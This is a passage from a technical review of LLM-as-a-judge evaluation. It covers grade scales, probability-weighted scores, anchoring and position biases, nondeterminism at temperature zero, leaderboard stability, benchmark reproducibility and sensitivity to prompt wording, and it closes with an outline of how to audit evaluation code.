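A score of 80 rises to 85 and still passes, while a score of 55 falls to 47.5 and still fails. No verdict changes, however many answers the evaluator collects. If the judge also gives partial credit for scores from 50 to 70, the second answer drops from partial credit to none, so the change can show up in the results.

Cole proves that a third grade is enough to rule out this hidden stretch if the underlying scores follow normal distributions and the cutoffs stay fixed. To see how visible a stretch would be in practice, Cole fitted the model to a judge's ratings of answers on seven criteria, for two tests in mathematics and science. About 17% of the ratings were partial credit, which the pass-or-fail version counted as failures. Cole then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases across the two tests. None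 of the stretches was visible in the pass-or-fail verdicts, but with three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected each one at least 96.5% of the time.

The first result was guaranteed, because Cole designed the stretches to leave every pass-or-fail verdict unchanged. The detection rate is a best case, because the test was given exact information about the scores before and after the change. Cole found no perfectly hidden change of this kind in ordinary training. The model also fit poorly on a third benchmark, HealthBench, which covers medical questions.

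A three-level scale can't distinguish real improvement from a change in style that raises the judge's scores on every criterion in the same pattern. Adding more levels wouldn't help, so an evaluator needs evidence from outside the judge.

### A reshuffled ranking

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from removing the middle grade. Six judges gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 to AI agents' plans for which software tools to use and in what order. The researchers compared these scores with reference scores between 0 and 1 that a program had calculated. When they converted the judges' scores to pass or fail, the new ranking of the judges had almost no correlation with the old one (rank correlation 0.03).

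Most of this follows from how Verma and colleagues converted the 0.5s. They changed a 0.5 to a 0 if the reference score was below 0.5 and to a 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 counted as correct. They acknowledge that this inflated the scores of judges that often gave 0.5.

A neutral rule would convert each 0.5 to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. We can estimate each judge's score under this rule by subtracting half its share of 0.5s from its published pass-or-fail score. This assumes that the researchers also rounded the reference scores to 0 or 1, as the size of some of the gains implies.

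| Judge | Verdicts of 0.5 (%) | Agreement, three grades (%) | Agreement, published pass/fail (%) | Agreement, coin toss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2 | 87.6 | 94.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0 | 87.5 | 95.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6 | 85.4 | 94.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2 | 84.8 | 96.6 | 82.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2 | 81.7 | 90.0 | 83.9 |

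GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 gave the most 0.5s and ranked in the top two under the published rule. When a coin toss replaces that rule, they fall to the bottom two, the top three judges are the same as with three grades, and the rank correlation with the original order rises to about 0.7. Removing the middle grade still changes the ranking somewhat, but the near-zero correlation comes mainly from the conversion rule.

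Verma and colleagues also argue that a 0.5 contains information about which way the judge was leaning. Their conversion can't test this, because it took the direction from the reference. The middle grade preserves more detail, but judges apply it less consistently than the other two. In the two pairs of judges examined most closely, about 95% or more of the disagreements involved at least one 0.5.

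### The mean of a judge's scores

All the effective-level figures above come from judges that report only their most probable score. If the software provides token probabilities and each score is a single token, an evaluator can instead use the probability-weighted mean described earlier.

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 9. For the first, it gives a 7 a probability of 0.6, an 8 a probability of 0.3 and a 9 a probability of 0.1. For the second, the probabilities are 0.5 for a 7, 0.3 for a 6 and 0.2 for a 5. The most probable score is 7 both times, so the answers tie. The means separate them:

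First answer: 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.5

Second answer: 7 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 6.3

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These cases come from only four judges and two datasets, so they are far from independent, and all four judges are now old.

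When judges rated one answer at a time without explaining their reasoning, using the mean score instead of the most probable one raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1 8B. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties, each of which counted as half a correct answer. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Breaking these ties accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points GPT-4o gained.

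With 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, and rounded the result to the nearest of the 99 levels, ties fell to 3% and accuracy was 86.5%. The probabilities contained finer distinctions than the most probable scores showed.

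Having the judge write an explanation before it scores can remove some of that detail. For GPT-4o, this cut the typical spread of the score probabilities by more than half, because the explanation had largely determined the score. When the mean of those probabilities was used as the score, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. But the same model did better with an explanation when it had to choose the better of two answers. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt for each type of judgment.

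A finer score also reduces contradictions between ratings and direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1 70B rate answers out of 100 and took the mean. The share of pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed fell from 23.3% with ordinary 1–5 ratings to 14.9%. Part of this drop comes from having fewer ties, because means are rarely equal and the study counted equal ratings as a contradiction whenever the judge preferred one answer in a direct comparison.

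An evaluator who lacks token probabilities can approximate the mean by asking the judge several times and averaging the scores, but the results are mixed. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten replies from GPT-4, the correlation with expert scores rose from 0.34 to 0.40 on the 1–5 scale and fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on the 1–10 scale. They used a temperature of 1 for the averaged replies and 0 for the single ones, so the drop may come from noisier individual scores.

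## What shifts a judge's use of the scale?

Scale anchoring is a shift in scores caused by cues about the scale rather than by the quality of the answer. For example, someone writing a judge's prompt with five levels of quality must choose which level to describe first, whether to label the levels 1 to 5 or E to A, and whether a high number means good or bad. The prompt may also contain a reference answer with its own score, or a score from an earlier round of review. Any of these can change the score a judge gives to the same answer.

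### Level order, labels and reference answers

A team at Ant Group was using a judge to evaluate a financial advice assistant when they noticed that adding one example of an answer worth a 4 changed the scores of unrelated answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested five judges on four sets of answers. Their baseline prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The table shows how many scores changed on their largest set, the 2,780 answers in BiGGen Bench, when they altered one part of that prompt.

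| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o (%) | Median of five judges (%) | Most affected judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 46.2 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 28.0 | 34.9 |
| Letters E to A | 18.2 | 25.1 | 30.5 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 21.8 | 33.0 |
| Reference answer marked 5 | 45.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |

Changing the order or the labels mostly had small effects. Scores moved by 0.2 to 0.5 points on average, and correlations with human ratings on this set moved by about 0.03 or less. Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, was the most affected by every change.

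Some of these scores would have changed anyway, because judges can score the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured it for other judges on the same benchmark. Repeating an identical prompt changed 3% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 19% of gpt-5-mini's.

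The last row of the table needs a different reading because a reference answer gives the judge new information as well as a number, so a changed score may be a better one. Li and colleagues also had models write weaker reference answers to fit levels 1 to 4. With one of these in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the answer under review a score similar to the reference's. The reference's text and score changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the number alone.

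### A rubric as a multiple-choice question

Choosing a score from a list is like answering a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour a score because of its position in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight judges. Each judge scored every answer with the five scores listed in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that followed only the score descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time, even if it gave every answer a 4.

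On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first place more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last. The other four judges picked each place between 18% and 25% of the time.

When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score. The gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8. Evaluators can avoid this by judging one criterion per call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does by default.

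Xu and colleagues also found that averaging scores over ten orders, instead of using the score from the usual order, changed the highest-ranked of four candidate answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain much of this. At temperature 0, the usual order gives nearly the same whole number each time, so the best answers often tie, and averaging separates them. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for any position, yet its top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

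### A failing score left in the prompt

Some pipelines send an answer back for revision until a judge passes it, and the earlier score may stay in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect on 20 texts of moderate to good quality. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

- The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
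- The prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- The prompt described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to 3.99, below the pass mark of 4.0, because an answer that had passed would not come back for another score. The texts never changed, so the earlier scores contained no information about their quality. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a valid score.

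The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
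| Llama-3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The median fall was about 0.24 points. Scores fell by only 0.05 points on average for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the third prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout. A prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score would help separate these effects. All the earlier scores were failing, so the results don't show whether a high score would raise ratings. Nothing available to the judges indicated that the scores were random, and a human reviewer who heard that a draft had just failed might reasonably mark it down too. Even if the lower rating is reasonable, the pipeline's second score is no longer an independent check.

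It's also unclear whether judges move their scores toward the earlier score or react to a record of failure. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and to 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The probabilities it gave to each score were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

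Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score had mixed results. The score GPT-4.1 gave that summary fell by 0.43 points with the normal prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into compliance categories. An incorrect earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% with the normal prompt, but accuracy was 74.4% with the warning. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

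### When 1 means excellent

Kim and colleagues tested whether judges follow the descriptions of the levels or the numbers attached to them. They reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, then converted each score r back to the usual direction as 6 − r. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match the score it gives on the usual scale.

To allow for ordinary variation, each judge also scored everything twice with the normal scale. The measure is

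reversal effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B's agreement with itself was 97.7% on the normal scale and 80.8% under reversal, a drop of about 17 percentage points. For gpt-5.4, the drop was only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Reversal agreement alone made the two judges look equally reliable.

The audit covered seven judges on five benchmarks. On the four benchmarks with five levels, the median reversal effect was about 5 points and the largest was 24.9, for gpt-4o-mini. On MT-Bench, which had ten levels, effects ranged from 6.7 to 33.3 points. Part of the effect may occur because the reversed prompt is harder to apply consistently. In a check on gpt-4o-mini, two reversed runs agreed slightly less often than two normal runs did, but allowing for this reduced the effect only from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

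### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Central-tendency bias is a rater's habit of avoiding the highest and lowest scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in a clinical test where patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Drawings are scored from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The main experiment used 597 drawings with existing human scores, about 100 at each level.

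GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best image model trained for the task. But it was often wrong at the ends of the scale, giving a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only three of those 100 a 5.

Scores can't go below 0 or above 5, so errors at the ends of the scale can only go inward, and any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern. For comparison, the trained image model made errors toward the centre on 25.6% of drawings, and GPT-5 did so on 34.0%. GPT-5 also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a scoring habit, because GPT-5 was able to give top marks. GPT-5 probably also had trouble telling a 4 from a 5, since a judge that was merely reluctant to give top marks would still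 give more of them to the better drawings.

Giving GPT-5 thirty scored example drawings, five for each level, helped it mainly with the best drawings. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. When the researchers removed the medical wording, in case it made the model cautious, accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

Other judges shift scores upward. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, human experts gave a median total of 16, while Claude and Gemini gave 18 and ChatGPT gave 19. In the baseline tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half the answers.

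### What the remedies gained

**Shuffling the scale's levels** and averaging the scores helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over ten balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings by a median of about 0.03 over the usual order, and by 0.08 at most. Random orders worked about as well. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

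Part of the improvement probably comes from finer scores. For Qwen3.5-9B, averaging scores sampled at a higher temperature raised the correlation on a set of stories from 0.22 to 0.31 but did not reduce the model's preference for particular places. Telling judges to ignore the order of the levels had almost no effect on that preference, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

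**Reversing the scale** and averaging the scores from both directions gives a similar result. Kim and colleagues found that this usually improved on a single run, but it did not clearly beat both averaging two normal runs and averaging two reversed runs in any of 20 comparisons. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging.

**A full-mark reference answer** helped GPT-4o more. With a reference answer marked 5 and a majority vote over three runs, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on FLASK, another of the sets used by Li and colleagues. The vote may account for part of the gain, and the method needs a good answer to every question. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) instead gives the judge a scored answer to a different question in the same category as a fixed point for its scale.

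**Correcting for favourite numbers** requires access to token probabilities. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the judge for a random number on the scale and record the probability of each one. An unbiased generator would give every number the same probability, u. The correction is

new p(k) ∝ p(k) × (u / r(k))^λ

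where p(k) is the judge's probability for score k, r(k) is its probability of producing k as a random number, and λ sets the strength. The new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and their weighted mean is the final score.

Suppose a judge rating from 1 to 5 gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 3 a probability of 0.4. When asked for random numbers from 1 to 5, it produces 4 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.1, while the uniform probability u is 0.2. At full strength (λ = 1), the correction halves the rating probability of a 4 and doubles that of a 3. After rescaling, they are 0.27 and 0.73, so the score falls from 3.6 to about 3.3.

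Asato and colleagues tested five open judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100, for the version in which the request for a random number includes the task instructions.

| Task | Average before | Average after | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 1.9 |
| Sentence relatedness | 56.3 | 61.7 | 0.1 |
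| Summary coherence | 34.4 | 38.0 | 4.0 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 13.0 | 13.8 | 0.8 |

The large average gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from Llama-3.1 8B, which rose from 7.5 to 47.0. On helpfulness, most of the judges gave too many 3s but rarely produced 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3s even more likely. Evidently, the random numbers a judge produces most often are not always the scores it gives most often. Choosing λ also requires some human-scored examples.

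### When a shift changes the result

If every score moves by the same amount, c, the difference between any two scores stays the same:

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

Rankings therefore stay the same, provided no scores are cut off at the end of the scale, but the number of answers that meet a fixed pass mark can change. With a pass mark of 4.0, answers scoring 4.1, 4.3 and 4.8 all pass. If each loses 0.4 points, they keep their order but only the highest passes.

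A drop in scores lowers the pass rate more when more scores lie just above the pass mark. In the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, an earlier failing score lowered Gemma-2 9B's average score by only 0.07 points but its pass rate by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as far, but its pass rate fell by 4.4 percentage points.

With the clock drawings, the effect of a scoring error also depends on the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. Scoring a 0 as a 1 doesn't change that result, but scoring a good drawing as a 3 creates a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

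Real shifts can affect some answers more than others. If only revised answers come with an earlier score, a first draft has an advantage over an equally good revision. Even so, rankings often stay much the same when individual scores change a lot. Kim and colleagues tested 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 of them, reversing the scale changed the ranking of systems no more than repeating the normal run did. One of the 25 was Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench, where reversal affected individual scores the most. Among benchmarks with more than two systems, the clearest exception was gpt-4o-mini on BiGGen Bench, where the normal and reversed rankings of four systems had a correlation of only 0.29.

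An evaluator who needs a fixed pass mark can adjust the judge's scores to match human ones. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a set of human-scored items and matching the mean and spread:

adjusted score = mₕ + (sₕ / sⱼ) × (score − mⱼ)

Here mₕ and sₕ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and mⱼ and sⱼ are those of the judge's scores. Rescaling needs a large enough set of human-scored items; *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that it gave no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40. Rescaling also can't undo ties. If a judge gives a 4 to both good and excellent answers, their scores will still be equal afterward.

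## Why does the same evaluation give different results when it is repeated?

An evaluator can repeat an evaluation by rerunning the same code, running the same benchmark through different code, or rewording the request to a judge. Rerunning the same code mostly changes individual verdicts, while using different code can reorder a whole leaderboard. Rewording the request has an effect between these two, and it depends heavily on the task.

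### Why temperature zero is not enough

Commercial services often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes these differences to rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

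A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, so the sums come out differently each time. The lab shows that this is mostly wrong. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result every time. What varies is the batch:

1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
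2. The software splits long sums among the cores in a way that suits the batch size.
3. A different split adds the numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the token probabilities.
4. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can decide which one the model picks.
5. Every later token depends on that choice, so the replies diverge.

In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a summary of the post, the replies matched for the first 102 tokens. A judge that explains itself before giving a verdict is therefore probably more affected by this variation than one that writes a single letter.

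The lab fixed this by rewriting the affected code so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same work was used to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program that runs open models. Evaluators who run open models can use such a mode, but those who use a commercial service need the provider to offer one.

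### Ten runs of the same judge

Ayyagari measured how much this matters for judges by having four of them assess the same stored answers from ten candidate models. Each judge assessed every answer ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version. On Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, which is another set of user requests, the judges compared each answer with one from an older reference model. On MT-Bench, they rated each answer from 1 to 10.

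The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict differs. If a judge prefers the candidate in seven of ten runs and the reference in three, the verdict differs in 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs, a flip rate of 47% for that item. The table gives averages over all items. For MT-Bench, the rate is how often two runs disagreed about which of two models did better on a question.

| Judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench, first turn (%) |
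|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 | 12.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | – | 14.71 |

The changes in verdict come from a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and only a quarter of these comparisons had a single dissenting verdict. Most of them look close, although an ambiguous prompt could also make the verdicts vary.

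These rates are lower limits because some services save a reply and return it when the same request arrives again, and Ayyagari did not turn this off. Haiku may look steadier than it is if the services reused its replies more often than other models'. Gemini kept the minimal reasoning budget from the pilot, which could have made it more or less stable.

### What the flips do to a leaderboard

Most of this noise cancels out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini, the study's main judge, produced the same top model, top three and top five in every run. No candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it.

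The other judges' rankings were less stable near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, even though it flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts, because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place.

Ayyagari also tested whether neighbouring models on the leaderboard were distinguishable. Each of the test's 20,000 rounds drew a random sample of the benchmark's prompts, with repeats allowed, picked one of the ten verdicts for each prompt, and recalculated the scores. A pair was unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the rounds. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2.

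The choice of prompts left more pairs unresolved than the judge's inconsistency did. When the test varied only the prompts and treated the judge as perfectly repeatable, six and four pairs were unresolved, the same numbers as before. When it varied only the judge's runs, three and two were unresolved. Across all seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding the judge's noise to the prompt sampling raised the total by only one pair. An evaluator who wants to separate close models should therefore add prompts before adding runs. The counts also depend on the models, since ten models of very different quality would leave fewer pairs unresolved.

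Results changed more when the judge was replaced than when the same judge was run again. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from answers cut off at a 2,048-token limit, because judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers.

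Repeating a whole evaluation also means generating new answers, which adds to the variation from the judge. Ayyagari cites work by Atil and colleagues, who found accuracy differences of up to 15% between repeated runs of models with supposedly deterministic settings.

### The same benchmark in different code

Anyone who rebuilds a benchmark from its published description has to choose the settings it leaves out. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks in their cybersecurity audit: prompt template, chat formatting, sampling, token limit, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator policy and aggregation. Of the 72 settings, 36 were undefined in the documentation and another 8 had conflicting values across the documentation and the released material, so a reader could recover only 28 from the documentation.

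The security subset of MMLU had one gap out of a possible nine, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench had eight each. Released code fills some of these gaps. For example, AthenaBench's paper omits the constant 7.7 from its severity formula, but a configuration file contains it. RedSage-Bench's code doesn't settle which temperature and token limit to use, because its two example set-ups have different values for both. SecBench comes with no prompt or evaluation code, so each evaluator has to write both.

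Berriche and colleagues compared the rankings under their standardized pipeline with the original ones to see how much these choices matter. A negative rank correlation means that the new order tends to reverse the old one.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Largest rise (places) | Largest fall (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU security subset | −0.47 | −0.71 to −0.25 | 6 | 7 |
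| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.15 | 7 | 5 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 7 | 5 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.58 | 6 | 4 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 3 | 5 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 4 | 4 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 5 | 3 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.81 | 5 | 3 |

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, but the median move across all 80 combinations of model and benchmark was two places. In 21 of those combinations, the model did not move.

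GPT-5.4 is the exception among the ten only because of how the audit ranked it on SecEval. The published rank shifts match its score after the token limit was corrected, not its original 0.3%. With the original score, GPT-5.4 would have climbed nine places, all ten models would have moved at least three places, and SecEval's correlation would be about −0.52.

Chance explains some of the reordering. The MMLU subset has only 100 questions, and all ten models scored between 74% and 90% on it under the standardized pipeline, with margins of error of up to 7.5 percentage points. But when Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, each of the 35 moves of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. This check somewhat overstates the certainty, because it held the original ranking fixed and did not include variation between repeated generations.

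The new extraction method also doesn't explain most of the reordering. Berriche and colleagues applied one regex to both the old and the new replies, then compared the regex with their judge on the new replies. On five of the eight benchmarks, the new replies reordered the models more than the new extractor did. On AthenaBench, the correlation was 0.34 when only the replies changed and 0.99 when only the extractor changed, so re-scoring stored replies would have shown almost none of the reordering on that benchmark.

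The standardized ranking isn't necessarily the right one either, because another careful team could have standardized the pipeline differently and got a different order. Berriche and colleagues name four choices that other evaluators could reasonably make differently: using a judge to extract answers, counting unreadable answers as wrong, refusing partial credit, and scoring generated text instead of probabilities. Giving partial credit for naming a related attacker, for instance, would raise a model's score on CTI-Bench's attribution task by up to 30 points. Standardization also lowered some scores, including Claude Sonnet 4.6's on SecEval (from 78.0% to 71.8%) and Primus-Nemotron's on the MMLU subset (from 87.0% to 76.0%).

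Even with identical prompts and scoring code, results can depend on whether the model is accessed through its API or its website. Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven systems through both the developer API and the chatbot website, five times each. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and pairs of runs agreed 2.1 points more often on whether an item was answered correctly. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and adjusting the sampling settings did not reliably close the gap. Providers don't reveal which model version serves each website reply, so different versions may account for part of the gap.

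### The same request in different words

Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense to measure how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. It has 880 items across four tasks, and each item comes with two instructions that should mean the same thing. For example, one pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a YES or NO answer.

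As in the scale-reversal tests by Kim and colleagues, exact repeats allow for the judge's ordinary variation:

wording effect = agreement across wordings − agreement on exact repeats

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating under both wordings 79.2% of the time, and 99.8% of the time when the same wording was repeated. Its wording effect is 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, so rewording changed about one rating in five beyond the judge's ordinary variation. The wording effect measures only consistency, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way still gets a perfect score of 0.

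Subtracting a judge's agreement on exact repeats from its agreement across wordings can make an erratic judge look robust. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating across wordings only 61.6% of the time, well below Haiku's rate. But it gave the same rating on exact repeats only 67.0% of the time, so its wording effect is just −0.054. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude results where agreement on repeats is below 90%, which removes 11 of 98.

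Running Haiku through an agent program instead of calling it directly produced the same result. Its agreement on repeated coherence ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its wording effect shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. Haiku therefore appeared less sensitive to wording even though its ratings had become less consistent.

The table shows the average effect over the remaining judges.

| Task | Judges | Average effect | Standard error, clustered by vendor | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
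|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Check a statement | 24 | −0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Pick the better response | 20 | −0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Pick the more relevant passage | 24 | −0.034 | 0.010 | No |

The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and seven are from the same vendor. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so they probably also respond similarly to changes in wording. Treating the judges as independent would make the averages look more precise than they are. Clustering by vendor accounts for this and makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large.

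Bellibatlu and colleagues then test whether each effect is larger than 0.02, which they consider the smallest difference that matters in practice. The coherence and factuality effects pass. The preference effect narrowly fails after a correction for running four tests, and the relevance effect fails by a wider margin. All four would have passed if the analysis had treated the judges as independent. The researchers chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. Only the coherence effect would also pass at 0.05.

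Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, which has more neighbouring values that a repeated rating can land on. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. That is still the largest of the four effects, but only about a third larger than the effect on factuality.

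Parsing also affects the measure, because a reply that cannot be parsed counts as a disagreement. On the relevance task, where some judges often broke the format, part of the apparent instability may come from formatting errors. Such errors hardly matter for coherence, where nearly every reply could be parsed.

The first version of JudgeSense had construction faults, and the researchers withdrew it after review. Its 75 items were written into the code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. The right answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One factuality prompt also reversed the meaning of YES and NO, so a judge that answered both versions of the prompt correctly appeared to contradict itself.

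The current version takes its items and labels from existing human-labelled datasets and shows each comparison in both orders. But it still assumes that the two instructions in a pair call for the same judgment. An automated check confirmed that they call for the same labels in the same direction, but no independent person or model rated the 40 pairs for equivalence. If "accurate" and "factually correct" mean slightly different things to a judge, some of the measured effect comes from the judge reasonably answering a different question.

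## How can evaluation code be audited?

An audit of evaluation code compares what the models wrote with what the pipeline recorded. A natural order is to save the replies, count the failures, test the extractor, score the replies a second way, read a sample, and recompute the ranking. If the replies are already saved, none of this requires running the candidate models again, and only the reading takes much human time.

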